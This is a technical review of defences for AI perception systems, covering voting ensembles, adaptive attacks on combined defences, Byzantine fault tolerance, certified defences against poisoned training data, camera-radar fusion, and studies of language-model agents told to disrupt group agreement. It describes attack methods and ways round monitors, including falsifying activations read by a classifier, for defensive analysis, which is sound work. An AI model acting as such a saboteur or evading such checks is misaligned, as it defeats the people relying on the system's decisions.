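Gao and colleagues conclude that voting makes the system much more robust, but they compare it with AlexNet, the weakest member. EfficientNetB0 would be a fairer baseline, and their results allow a rough comparison with it. EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total weight, so its label always wins the weighted count, whatever the other two models output. On unaltered images, the weighted count and EfficientNetB0 alone have identical results, including 16 severe errors and 25 minor ones.

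EfficientNetB0 alone and the weighted count should also match on attacked images, but under the ten-step attack EfficientNetB0 scored 55.47% and the weighted count scored 60.74%. The most likely explanation is that Gao and colleagues tested the single models and the vote on different sets of attacked images. They don't report which model they used to design the images for the vote, and they describe no attack aimed at the combined output. When they allowed larger changes to the images, each single model lost another four to six points, but the weighted soft vote stayed at about 62%. Larger changes should have helped an attacker aiming at the vote. The experiment therefore probably measures how well attacks on single models transfer to a vote.

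If that is right, the weighted count shows how EfficientNetB0 would have done on the same images as the vote. The weighted soft vote then beats its best member by about one and a half points, compared with fifteen points over AlexNet. The advantage was similar on ArTS, a second collection of sign photographs, where the vote scored 93.07% and its best member 91.69%.

The schemes are almost equally accurate under the ten-step attack, but a majority vote on labels made 338 severe errors and the weighted soft vote made only 48. The safety weights account for little of that difference, because a soft vote without them made only 66. The majority vote was at a disadvantage because it used AlexNet's answer when all three models chose different labels, and attacks may well have caused many such splits. The weights still helped, and on ArTS they cut the soft vote's severe errors from 38 to 15.

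Gao and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to propose weights from the same error data. With those weights, the soft vote was slightly more accurate under the ten-step attack, at 62.36%, but less safe, with 58 severe errors.

### Attacks aimed at the whole group

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They assumed an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the models and every defence. They tried to defeat three combinations of defences while changing the images as little as possible.

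The combination most like a vote had a general classifier trained on all ten handwritten digits and up to 20 specialists, each trained on only some of them. Abbasi and Gagné, who designed it, expected that an altered image would not fool all the relevant members, so low agreement would reveal the attack. This worked against attacks that did not take the specialists into account. Warren He and colleagues then picked a wrong digit at random for each image and looked for an alteration that would make every relevant member choose it. They succeeded with every image they tried.

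Another combination, called feature squeezing, resembles Machida's idea of showing one model several altered copies. It compares the model's outputs on three versions of an image: the original, one with fewer colours or shades, and one with the pixels smoothed. A large difference triggers an alarm. The designers of feature squeezing reported that a detector of this kind was right 99.74% of the time when the attacker didn't know about it.

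He and colleagues again succeeded with every image. On small colour photographs, their altered images produced less disagreement among the three versions than the genuine photographs did, with average scores of 0.168 and 0.225 respectively. A more sensitive alarm would therefore probably have flagged genuine photographs before altered ones.

The last combination joined three attack detectors that separate teams had designed, and raised an alarm if any of them did. It also failed, partly because some attacks transferred from one detector to another. Images designed to evade either of the other two detectors also evaded the one by Feinman and colleagues more than 90% of the time, while images designed to evade Feinman's detector evaded the others only about 20% of the time. Adding a weak detector to a stronger one gave the attacker little extra work.

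He and colleagues measured the cost of each attack by adding up the squares of all the pixel changes and taking the square root, with brightness running from 0 to 1:

| Combination | Images | Change needed, no defence | Change needed, strongest part | Change needed, whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists and generalist | Digits | 1.38 | Not reported | 2.50 |
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
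| Feature squeezing | Colour photographs | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Three detectors | Colour photographs | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.18 |

The specialists increased the size of the change needed to fool the system by 81%, and the three detectors increased it by about 60%. This hardly matters for the photographs, because a change of 0.18, spread evenly over the image, would alter each colour value by about 0.3% of its range. For the digits, a change of 4.76 would alter every pixel by about 17% of its range, which a person would probably notice, although He and colleagues call these changes small too. That would protect a system only if somebody looked at the images.

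On the photographs, feature squeezing as a whole probably seems weaker than its strongest part, the colour reduction, only because the search missed smaller changes that defeat the colour reduction alone. An image that gets past the whole combination will nearly always defeat the colour reduction too, so defeating the colour reduction alone can't require a much larger change. The figure of 0.945 is the smallest change that He and colleagues found. All the figures in the table are therefore upper limits, and a more thorough attacker might need smaller changes.

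### Why the experiments disagree

The results differ mainly because the attackers knew different things and were trying to fool different models. Feature squeezing and the specialists both did well in their designers' tests but failed in He and colleagues' tests, where the attacker took the defences into account. Hsu and colleagues designed their main attack against the best tree alone, and Gao and colleagues probably didn't aim theirs at the vote. Those experiments show how well a group resists an attack aimed at something else.

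The attacks also differed in strength. Gao and colleagues limited the size of the change and used at most ten steps, and even their undefended single models still read roughly half of the signs correctly. He and colleagues set no fixed limit on the change, searched until they had fooled the system, and then reported how large the change was. Their complete success is therefore not directly comparable with the 62% accuracy in the traffic-sign experiment. He and colleagues also warn that a one-step attack can fail where repeated ones succeed, so passing only that test is very weak evidence that a defence works.

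A vote among varied models should stop some attacks by someone who has a copy of one member or has to guess what the members are like, because those attacks must transfer to models they weren't built against. A designer who expects an adaptive attacker needs a stronger defence, such as a vote with a certificate, which proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the result.

He and colleagues used small images and defences from 2017, so their results don't prove that every later ensemble would fail.

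### Defences that weaken each other

Since a vote is not enough, a designer may also want to strengthen each model. But defences can interfere with one another. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, identify two causes. A later defence can overwrite changes that an earlier one made, or it can remove a weakness in the model that the earlier one relied on.

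Watermarks are an example of the second problem. The owner of a model can train it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, to make stolen copies recognisable. Such a watermark is technically a backdoor. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the right answers on attacked images, tends to suppress these unusual answers. A team that uses it to protect the models in a vote may be unable to recognise a stolen copy of one, which an attacker can use to prepare an attack. Duddu and colleagues cite later work that avoided this conflict by using watermarks that differ from ordinary images by more than the training covers.

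Some defences support each other. Differential privacy protects the people in the training data by limiting how much any single record can influence a model, which also limits the influence of poisoned records.

Duddu and colleagues found that a common rule of thumb for combining defences, applying each at a different stage (before, during or after training), is a poor guide. They propose a short series of questions instead. If two defences act at the same stage, the main question is whether the later one changes the whole model or dataset, which would overwrite the earlier one. If they act at different stages, the question is whether the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes.

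They tested both methods on 30 combinations that nobody had studied before, using pictures of clothing and faces. Their questions had a balanced accuracy of 86% in predicting whether a combination would work, compared with 36% for the rule of thumb. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates of correct predictions for combinations that work and for those that don't, so random guessing would score 50%. The method predicts whether each defence will still work, but not how much accuracy the model will lose on ordinary inputs.

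Diversity also conflicts with privacy. Hsu and colleagues trained sets of decision trees on 100 records at a time and tried to reconstruct the records from up to 200 of the trees. They recovered the data more accurately from widely differing trees than from similar ones, because each different tree adds new information about the data. They suggest that organisations keep a varied set of models for their own use but limit how many they disclose.

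## How many compromised members can a vote survive?

An altered image leaves the models intact, but an attacker who replaces a model file or breaks into one of the computers can choose that member's votes. Engineers call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending misleading outputs chosen to do harm. If the attacker can't tamper with the voter, 2f + 1 members are enough to outvote f Byzantine ones among them. If the members have no such voter and must agree by exchanging unsigned messages, they need 3f + 1. Tolerating two Byzantine members therefore takes five members with a tamper-proof voter, or seven without one. Both limits hold only if the attacker compromises no more than f members, which designers usually have to assume and can occasionally prove.

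### Five members and a trusted voter

If an attacker controls two of the patrol boat's five classifiers, the three honest ones can still outvote the two Byzantine ones. When the contact is a crewed boat, the honest classifiers output "boat", the Byzantine ones output "buoy", and the voter reports "boat" by three to two. With only four classifiers, the vote would be tied. In general, the honest members must outnumber the Byzantine ones, so surviving f Byzantine members takes at least 2f + 1 members in total.

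This count assumes that every honest member is right. If one of the three honest classifiers also mistakes the boat for a buoy, the wrong answer wins three to two. A vote between two answers needs 2(f + e) + 1 members to survive f Byzantine members and e honest mistakes, or seven members for two Byzantine members and one mistake.

Honest members' mistakes can make a compromised vote less accurate than a single honest classifier. Suppose each honest classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs, independently of the others. If two of five members are Byzantine, the vote is sure to be right only when all three honest members are right, which happens on 72.9% of inputs. It can therefore fail on the other 27.1%, compared with 10% for a single honest classifier. Shared errors among honest members, which weaken an ordinary vote, help a little here because they affect fewer inputs in total, but the failure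 rate can't fall below 10%.

### Seven members without a trusted voter

A trusted voter is a single component that every member reports to. A fleet of boats may not have one, and even on one boat a designer may prefer several computers that each run their own copy of the voter. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many members such an arrangement needs. They described the members as generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger even though some are traitors.

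The difficulty already appears with three boats, one of them Byzantine. The lead boat orders the other two to turn or to hold course, and those two then tell each other what they heard. Suppose the second boat hears "turn" from the lead boat, while the third boat reports that its own order was "hold". There are two possible explanations:

- The lead boat is honest and ordered both to turn, and the third boat is misreporting the order. The second boat should turn.
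- The lead boat is Byzantine and sent different orders to the two boats, and the third boat is reporting honestly. The second and third boats should do the same thing, whatever it is.

The second boat receives identical messages in both cases, so it has to act the same way in both. It must turn, because otherwise it would disobey an honest leader in the first case. By the same reasoning, the third boat must obey the order it received directly. In the second case that order was "hold", so the two honest boats do different things.

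Six boats also can't reach agreement when two of them are Byzantine. If they could, three computers could each simulate two boats and solve the three-boat problem, which has no solution. The same argument rules out agreement in any group of 3f or fewer members when f of them are Byzantine.

Seven boats can succeed by relaying messages. The lead boat sends its order to the other six. Each of the six passes on what it received to the other five, and each of those passes on what it heard to the remaining four. Every boat then works out by majority what each of the six received, and follows the majority of those six results, with a default order agreed in advance for ties. If the lead boat is honest, at least four of the other six are honest, and the true order wins by at least four to two. If the lead boat is Byzantine, at most one of the other six is, and the relayed reports allow the five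 honest boats to reach the same six results, so they all take the same action even if the lead boat sent contradictory orders.

Agreement on one order takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages. If all seven boats share their observations this way and then vote on them, they send 1,092 messages.

Lamport and colleagues also showed that approximate agreement, such as agreeing on a starting time to within ten minutes, needs just as many members as exact agreement. They also pointed out that connecting every computer to a sensor by the same wire doesn't guarantee that they all get the same reading, because a faulty sensor can send a borderline signal that some computers read as 0 and others as 1. Their algorithm ensures that all honest computers use the same reading, but that reading may be wrong, so an important measurement still needs several sensors.

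Signatures reduce the number of members needed. If no one can forge or alter a signed order, the others can catch a lead boat that signs both "turn" and "hold" by comparing copies. Honest members can then agree on an order however many of the others are Byzantine. But if they are voting on what they observed, they still need an honest majority for the result to be right, so tolerating two Byzantine members again requires five in total.

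The limits also assume that messages arrive, that the receiver knows who sent them, and that members can notice when a message is missing. An opponent who jams the link between two honest boats breaks the first assumption without compromising either boat. Lamport and colleagues treat a failed link like a failed member, so each jammed link counts towards the f failures the vote can survive.

### The attacker must reach only f members

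A designer cannot work out f from this arithmetic. Five copies of the same program have the same vulnerabilities, so someone who can break into one can probably break into all five. A single altered image can fool every member without a break-in. An attacker who controls the only supplier of training data can corrupt all the models before anybody installs them. In these cases, adding two members of the same kind lets the vote survive only one more Byzantine member, while the attacker can compromise both of the new ones.

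Designers therefore have to limit how far one attack can spread. They can use different software and suppliers, keep the computers apart, and avoid giving any one person access to every computer. For poisoned training data, they can even prove a limit on how far an attack can spread.

### A certificate against poisoned data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate parts and train one model on each. Inserting a poisoned example or deleting an existing one changes only one part, so it can affect only one model. The models then vote, and the size of the winner's lead determines the vote's certificate, which is the amount of poisoning the answer is guaranteed to survive.

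The proof requires that the part an example goes into depend only on the example itself, because otherwise one insertion could shift many others into new parts. Levine and Feizi choose the part for each image by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. Training must also be repeatable, so that an untouched part always produces the same model. To ensure this, they sort the examples before training and fix the random numbers that the training program uses.

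Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16. The lead is 18. A poisoned model can at worst switch its vote from the leader to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Nine switches therefore produce a tie at 25 each. Levine and Feizi number the possible labels and break ties in favour of the lower number, so the certificate depends on which label that is:

certified number = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down,

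where t is 1 if the runner-up has the lower number and 0 if the winner has it. If the winner has the lower number, it survives the tie and the certificate covers nine insertions or deletions. If the runner-up has it, the formula gives 8.5, and the certificate covers eight. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may fall into a different part. Either certificate therefore covers four altered examples.

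The 2f + 1 limit is a special case of this arithmetic. When five members vote unanimously, their lead is five, and half of that, rounded down, gives two compromised members that the vote can survive. The 2f + 1 limit assumes that the honest members agree, but the certificate uses the models' actual lead on each input, so the number of compromised members it covers can be large for a clear photograph and zero for a blurred one.

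The protection reduces accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Training images | Number of models | Average model correct | Vote correct | Certified for half the test images |
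|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

On the digits, 3,000 models that are each right about half the time are right 93% of the time when they vote. Their wrong votes are spread over nine other digits, so the right digit usually gets the most votes. Adding models raises the highest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but on the photographs it made results worse because the weaker models produced smaller leads.

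The certificate covers at most nine insertions among 50,000 photographs, far fewer than the few thousand mislabelled pictures of grey inflatable boats in the earlier coastguard example. The vote might still survive that attack, but the certificate wouldn't guarantee it. Even within the limit, the certificate guarantees only that the poisoning won't change the answer, not that the answer is correct.

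Levine and Feizi got much better results when they assumed that the attacker could change labels but not images. Each model could then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part of the data. On the photographs, a vote of 1,000 such models was right 89.02% of the time, and it stayed right on half of the test images even with 392 changed labels. This assumption would suit a coastguard that takes its own photographs and hires a contractor to label them.

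*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning* (2023) points out that these votes also protect against backdoors, provided that the hidden trigger doesn't work on models trained on clean data. The certificate doesn't cover evasion attacks.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the method's certificates by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed pattern, which gives each model more to learn from. Other methods draw random subsets of the data, but their guarantees hold only with a certain probability. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that splitting the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if each model learns from as few examples as possible. The argument depends on a conjecture about how much poisoning any learner can survive.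 If the conjecture is right, large improvements will have to come from models that need less data rather than from better voting.

### Restoring compromised modules

A certificate limits what an attacker can do before a system goes into service. During operation, an attacker who has compromised one member can go on to compromise others until most of them are compromised. Regularly restoring members to a clean state makes this harder, because the attacker has to control a majority at the same time.

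*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) combines three perception modules with a voter and a mechanism that reloads modules from a safe copy. A module that stops responding is restarted immediately. A compromised module may keep responding on time to avoid detection, so the mechanism also restarts modules on a timer. When two or three modules are running, at least two must agree before the voter passes on a result. When only one is running, the voter accepts its output.

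The design assumes that nobody can attack the voter or the restoration mechanism. Wen and colleagues justify this on the grounds that both are simple, and suggest putting them in dedicated hardware or in a small, formally verified layer of software. A group of three members can then survive one Byzantine member at a time, which is consistent with the 2f + 1 limit.

They tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, on eight routes that took about 30 seconds each. The modules were three sizes of the same object detector, YOLOv5. The average time to compromise a module was eight seconds, and the mechanism restarted one every three seconds. Wen and colleagues drove each route five times with restoration and five times without it:

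| | With restoration | Without restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 0 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Average share of frames in collision | 0% | 33.54% |

On one route they also varied the restart interval. In five runs at each interval, the car collided in none at three seconds, one at five seconds, two at seven seconds and three at nine seconds. Five runs are too few to distinguish neighbouring intervals, but the trend is plausible because longer intervals give compromised modules more time to accumulate.

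The difference between 0 and 33 collisions is far too large to be chance. It is less clear how well the result would carry over to a real attack, because Wen and colleagues simulated a compromise by changing some of a model's weights at random, which damages its output but doesn't steer it towards a chosen error. Two damaged modules will often disagree, and the voter then gives no output, so the car keeps its speed and steering unchanged. Some of the collisions may therefore have happened because the car received no new information. An attacker who controlled two modules could instead make them agree that the road is empty.

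The simulation also gave the restoration mechanism an advantage. Compromised modules had a two-thirds chance of priority at each timed restart, although a real mechanism wouldn't know which modules were compromised. If one of three modules were compromised, a random choice would pick it only a third of the time. A restart removes an intruder or repairs corrupted memory, but it doesn't fix poisoned weights or stop the same image from fooling the model again. Wen and colleagues suggest loading a different model at each restart, which would help if the new model doesn't have the same weakness.

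They also compared systems of different sizes, using a mathematical model with much slower attacks. Timed restoration raised the estimated reliability of a three-module system from 90.3% to 95.3%, and of a two-module system from 94.4% to 96.7%. The two-module system did better because its voter gives no output when the modules disagree, and the calculation doesn't count a missing output as an error. The advantage therefore applies only to systems with a safe fallback.

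Some of the figures behind this comparison look wrong. The reliability listed for three compromised modules is 92.7%, which is higher than the 88.2% for two healthy modules and one compromised one. The formula for three modules that are all healthy or all compromised multiplies one term by the error rate twice. With the general formula Wen and colleagues quote earlier, three compromised modules would score about 79.9%, and three healthy ones 94.7% instead of 98.9%. Correcting this would lower the results for three modules, so two would still do better.

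### Language-model agents that have to agree

The relaying boats follow a fixed procedure, but language-model agents write their own messages and decide whom to believe and when to stop. Two recent studies of such groups seem to contradict each other. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, March 2026) found that one Byzantine agent could wreck a group's ability to agree. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) reported that groups of seven could tolerate six Byzantine agents, beyond the classical limit of two.

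The studies used the word "Byzantine" for different things and set different tasks:

| | Berdoz and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Agree on a number between 0 and 50 | Answer a mathematics or safety question |
| Honest agents | Eight copies of Qwen3-14B | One GPT-4o-mini |
| Byzantine agents | One to four, told to prevent agreement | Up to six copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model |
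| Success | All honest agents hold the same number, which one of them started with, when the game stops | The group's combined answer is correct |
| Trials | 25 games per setting | 10 selected questions per network |
| Main result | Most failures were time-outs | With six Byzantine agents and every agent linked, 90% correct on mathematics and 80% on safety |

Zheng and colleagues' published instructions were for every agent to be a helpful assistant, so the weaker models in their tests were not trying to mislead anyone. The "attack strategies" describe only where the weaker models sit in the network. The tests used questions that the stronger model usually got right and the weaker one often got wrong.

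Many of the supposedly Byzantine agents gave correct first answers. In the fully linked network, 62.86% of first answers to the mathematics questions were correct, an average of 4.4 agents out of seven. If six agents had always answered wrongly, this figure could not have exceeded 14.3%. A plain majority vote might therefore have done well on many of the questions.

On the safety questions, only 27% of the first answers were acceptable, but 74% were after the agents had read one another's responses. This suggests that a weaker model can recognise a better answer, which is useful in a group of honest agents. An agent under an attacker's control, however, has no reason to change its answer. Within the classical limit, agreement is guaranteed whatever the Byzantine members do, so a test with cooperative members can't show that language models exceed that limit.

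Berdoz and colleagues tested groups with hostile agents, but groups without any also often failed. Only 41.6% of 600 games among honest agents ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse, with success falling from 46.6% for four agents to 33.3% for sixteen. Even though no agents were Byzantine, mentioning that some might be reduced Qwen3-14B's success from 75.4% to 59.1%.

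When hostile (Byzantine) agents were present, the groups rarely settled on an invalid number. They usually ran out of time after 50 rounds, probably in part because at least two-thirds of all agents, counting the Byzantine ones, had to vote to stop. If one Byzantine agent voted to continue, six of the eight honest agents had to vote to stop. If three or four did, all eight had to, so a single hesitant honest agent could keep the game going.

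These failures came from the agents rather than from a mathematical limit. Groups with one to three Byzantine agents had enough honest members to satisfy the 3f + 1 rule, and only the group with four was one member short. The hostile agents also had to send the same message to everyone, which removes the difficulty that makes 3f + 1 necessary. When all agents are honest, a few lines of ordinary code would succeed every time, for instance by having everyone adopt the first agent's number.

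Designers who need a reliable decision from several agents would therefore do better to have each agent answer separately and let an ordinary program count the votes. The 2f + 1 limit then applies again and the program needs protection, but the decision doesn't depend on how well the agents negotiate. Berdoz and colleagues tested only one hostile strategy and two models from one family, both far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so stronger agents might negotiate better.

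### Weighting agents by confidence

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a voting rule that gives more influence to confident agents. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, so one very confident agent can outweigh six others. The number of supporters matters only in a tie.

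In the simpler version, each agent states its own confidence between 0 and 1, so a hostile agent could claim a confidence of 1. Groups of one GPT-4o-mini and six GPT-3.5-turbo agents got 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions right, depending on the network, but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions. The fully linked network scored 30% on the safety questions, compared with 80% in the earlier test without confidence weighting.

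The other version uses a small classifier, instead of the agents' own reports, to estimate whether an answer is right. The classifier reads a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing the answer. Zheng and colleagues trained it on answers they had already marked right or wrong. They tested this version with one Llama 3.1 agent and six older Llama 3 agents. It chose the right answer to all ten questions in every network, although only one of the seven agents was right at the start.

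The perfect score came from only ten questions, so the true success rate could be as low as about 74%. The honest agent was also always the newer model, Llama 3.1, so a classifier that simply gave that model higher scores would have done equally well. A real attacker who had taken over an agent's computer might also be able to falsify the activations, and this experiment doesn't show how the method would perform against such an attacker.

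Even a correct combined answer may not reach every agent. Zheng and colleagues tested a star-shaped network, in which all messages pass through one central agent, and used one of the weaker models as that agent. The combined answer was right every time, but only two of the seven agents ended up with it. If each agent had acted on its own conclusion, five would have done the wrong thing. Lamport and colleagues identified the underlying problem in 1982, when they showed that no method can guarantee that an order reaches a member whose every connection runs through traitors.

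## Does checking one sensor against another help?

Checking one sensor against another works well when an attack affects only one of them and the system gives the others enough weight to correct the error. Unlike classifiers that share one camera frame, a camera and a radar measure different physical properties, so an attacker usually needs a different method for each. But some systems that combine the two rely so heavily on the camera that a working radar can't make up for the camera's errors. Since 2021, researchers have also misled several kinds of sensor with a single object.

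### What a different sensor adds

A camera records colour and texture. Radar and lidar measure distance directly, radar with radio waves and lidar with laser pulses. A sticker or a coat of paint changes an object's colours but not its shape, so it barely affects lidar. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) write that designers treat a combination of sensors as a general defence because they assume an attacker will not or cannot attack all of them at once. If that holds, at least one sensor still supplies correct readings, and some method of combining the sensors could detect or prevent the attack.

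A correct reading from one sensor isn't enough to fix another's error, because the system must also know which sensor to believe. If the camera model outputs "buoy" and the radar track shows a moving boat, the disagreement shows only that something is wrong. The sensors must also measure something in common for the check to work. A radar can confirm that there is a sign beside the road, but it can't read the speed limit on it.

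### Where the readings come together

Engineers call the combination sensor fusion, and they can do it at three stages:

- Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed readings, so a false reading from one sensor can affect everything the system computes afterwards.
- Intermediate fusion extracts features from each sensor separately and then merges them, so an attacker can do the most damage by corrupting whichever sensor the network has learned to rely on.
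- Late fusion combines finished detections from each sensor, so it can accept a false object if the attacker misleads each sensor separately into detecting the same thing.

Researchers have tested sensor fusion much less than the sensors themselves. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of road vehicles and counted only six that attacked the fusion stage. Sixteen of the studies proposed defences that use several sensors, often without evidence that these would stop the attack in question.

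Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, provide some of the missing evidence. They tested five published methods of fusing camera and radar data on recordings of real drives. Two of the methods detect objects and three estimate distances. Zhou and colleagues attacked one sensor at a time and left the other untouched, which is the situation where fusion should help most. They blurred or distorted the camera images, and they removed, added or shifted radar points. The table shows how much accuracy the two object detectors, RADIANT and CRN, lost:

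| Attack | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: weakest vertical motion blur | 20% | 14% |
| Camera: strongest vertical motion blur | 25% | 25% |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | 3% | 3% |
| Radar: 50% more points, all false | 2% | 7% |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 4% | 8% |

The detectors hardly needed the radar. Zhou and colleagues explain that such systems typically propose objects from the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This protects the result from many false radar points, but it presumably also discards genuine echoes from objects that the camera missed, so the radar can't correct the camera's errors.

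The camera results may be even worse than they look, because the attacks altered only the front camera's images and the cars in this dataset carry six cameras. Both detectors lost about a quarter of their accuracy under most of the strongest camera attacks, and making the blur stronger hardly changed that. A likely explanation is that the front camera contributes about a quarter of the score and the radar compensated for almost none of its loss.

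The distance estimators degraded more. Zhou and colleagues highlight a 251% increase in error under the weakest vertical motion blur, but that figure is for the worst of the three methods. The error of the other two rose by about 100% and by less than 50%. The study left out early-fusion methods because their code was not public.

### The Plymouth system

Zhou and colleagues recommend explicit checks on whether the sensors agree. Researchers at the University of Plymouth had already built such checks for uncrewed vessels. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) describe a system that helps an operator ashore judge what is around the vessel. They collected data with an uncrewed boat, the *Bauza*, off Plymouth on several days between 2022 and 2024. They also demonstrated attacks and defences at sea, but their numerical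 results come from recorded scenes.

The system combines a camera, a radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position, identity and size. It puts all three on one screen image, then runs three detection models on that image, one for each source. Each detection has a label, a position and a confidence between 0 and 1. Three checks then adjust the confidence:

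- *Multisensor validation* looks for matching detections. A ship that broadcasts a position within radar range should also produce a radar echo, so a missing echo counts against it.
- *Position validation* tests whether the matching detections are in the same place. A 3 × 3 matrix converts a position on the radar display into a position in the camera picture. Because the conversion is inexact, the system works with probabilities and penalises only unlikely mismatches.
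- *Metadata validation* compares the ship's broadcast length and width with the size of its radar echo. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, labels each pair as plausible or anomalous.

The security-aware confidence score is

final score = C + s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + s₃δ₃, kept between 0 and 1.

C is the model's original confidence, and each δ is the amount that one check can add or subtract. Each s is +1 if the detection passes that check and −1 if it fails. The score measures how well the other sensors support a detection. It isn't a probability, because the developer chooses the amounts. The system shows a low-scoring detection to the operator instead of removing it.

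The amount that each check adds or subtracts matters a great deal. Suppose someone broadcasts a false position for a tanker at a place where a buoy produces a real radar echo. The false tanker passes the first two checks and fails the third, because the echo is too small. If its original confidence is 0.8 and each check is worth 0.3, the formula gives 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.1. The system limits this to 1, so the false tanker gets full confidence even though it failed a check.

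The published algorithm gives a different answer from the formula because it applies the limit after every check. The score goes from 0.8 to 1, stays at 1, and then falls to 0.7. If the failed check came first, the score would fall to 0.5 and then rise to 1. A developer could avoid both problems by making a failed size check subtract more from the score than the other two checks can add.

### What "up to 100%" means

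Walter and colleagues report that their system reduced loss by up to 35% for perturbations affecting several sources, and by up to 100% for adversarial patches and for spoofing. Loss here is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. Lower is better:

| Test | Models alone | With the three checks | Reduction | Best conventional defence |
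|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% | Not tested |
| Perturbed screen image | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch against the camera model | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
| One spoofed AIS or radar signal | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% | Not tested |
| Three spoofed signals | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | Not tested |
| Five spoofed signals | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | Not tested |

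The perturbation attack altered the screen image to make the AIS and radar models detect contacts that did not exist. The attacker could see the models' confidence but not their internal workings. The checks lowered the system's average confidence in a false contact from 0.69 to 0.54, so most false contacts were not rejected. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from an image, did considerably better. Walter and colleagues object that its results varied more, that attackers can design changes to survive it, and that it may erase distant boats. Those are good reasons not to rely on compression alone, but a vessel could use it alongside the checks, as they suggest.

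The study's clearest evidence that a second sensor can stop an attack that defeats the first comes from its patch attack on the camera model. The attacker had full access to that model, but the attack affected no other sensor. Neither the radar nor AIS showed a matching contact, so false detections fell to zero. Adversarial training, which added 197 patches to the training data, reduced the loss by only about 22%.

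The 100% figure for spoofing applies only to a single false signal. With three, the average false contact still scored 0.69, compared with 0.80 without the checks. Walter and colleagues argue that more spoofed contacts give the checks more information. That would explain the improvement from three to five, but not the much larger drop in performance from one to three. More likely, a lone false signal has nothing to match, while several can appear to confirm one another.

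All of these attacks added false contacts rather than hiding a real one, which is what the painted hull in the patrol-boat example is meant to do. Hiding may be harder for this system to handle, because if the camera misses the boat, the boat's real radar echo has no matching camera detection. The multisensor check could then lower the radar's score even though the radar was right.

The checks also increased the average processing time per image from 0.10 seconds for the models alone to 0.28 seconds. Walter and colleagues note that an attacker might overload the system with many contacts, but they did not test this.

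### Attacks that coordinate several sources

While testing the design, Walter and colleagues found that a coordinated attack could defeat a basic fusion system. The attack combined well-placed false AIS messages with a small object, such as a buoy, that both the radar and the camera could detect. They then added stronger checks. The size comparison is aimed at this kind of deception, but they don't report separately how often it stopped such attacks.

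None of Walter and colleagues' four experiments included an adaptive attacker. They assume that passing all three checks would be very difficult, because a false tanker would need a radar echo of the right size. They aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, which is reasonable against criminals but offers less protection against a navy. The difficulty also depends on what the attacker claims. Someone who passes off a fishing boat as another of similar size already has a suitable echo.

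Khan and colleagues simulated a coordinated attack on a road vehicle using an infrared laser and false lidar signals. The fusion system accepted the resulting phantom objects with high confidence. This was a digital proof of concept, so it shows a gap in the fusion logic but not how easy the attack would be to carry out on a road.

### One object, several sensors

An attacker doesn't always need a separate attack for each sensor. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that a single object could make both camera and lidar models fail to detect it. An object's shape, unlike its paint, affects both the camera image and the laser returns, so they searched for small changes to the shapes of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, that would mislead both models. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the fusion system.

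The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against the fusion methods in two open-source driving systems, across 100 recorded driving scenes for each object. Objects designed to fool one fusion method also fooled another about 75% of the time, so an attacker might not need a copy of the exact system.

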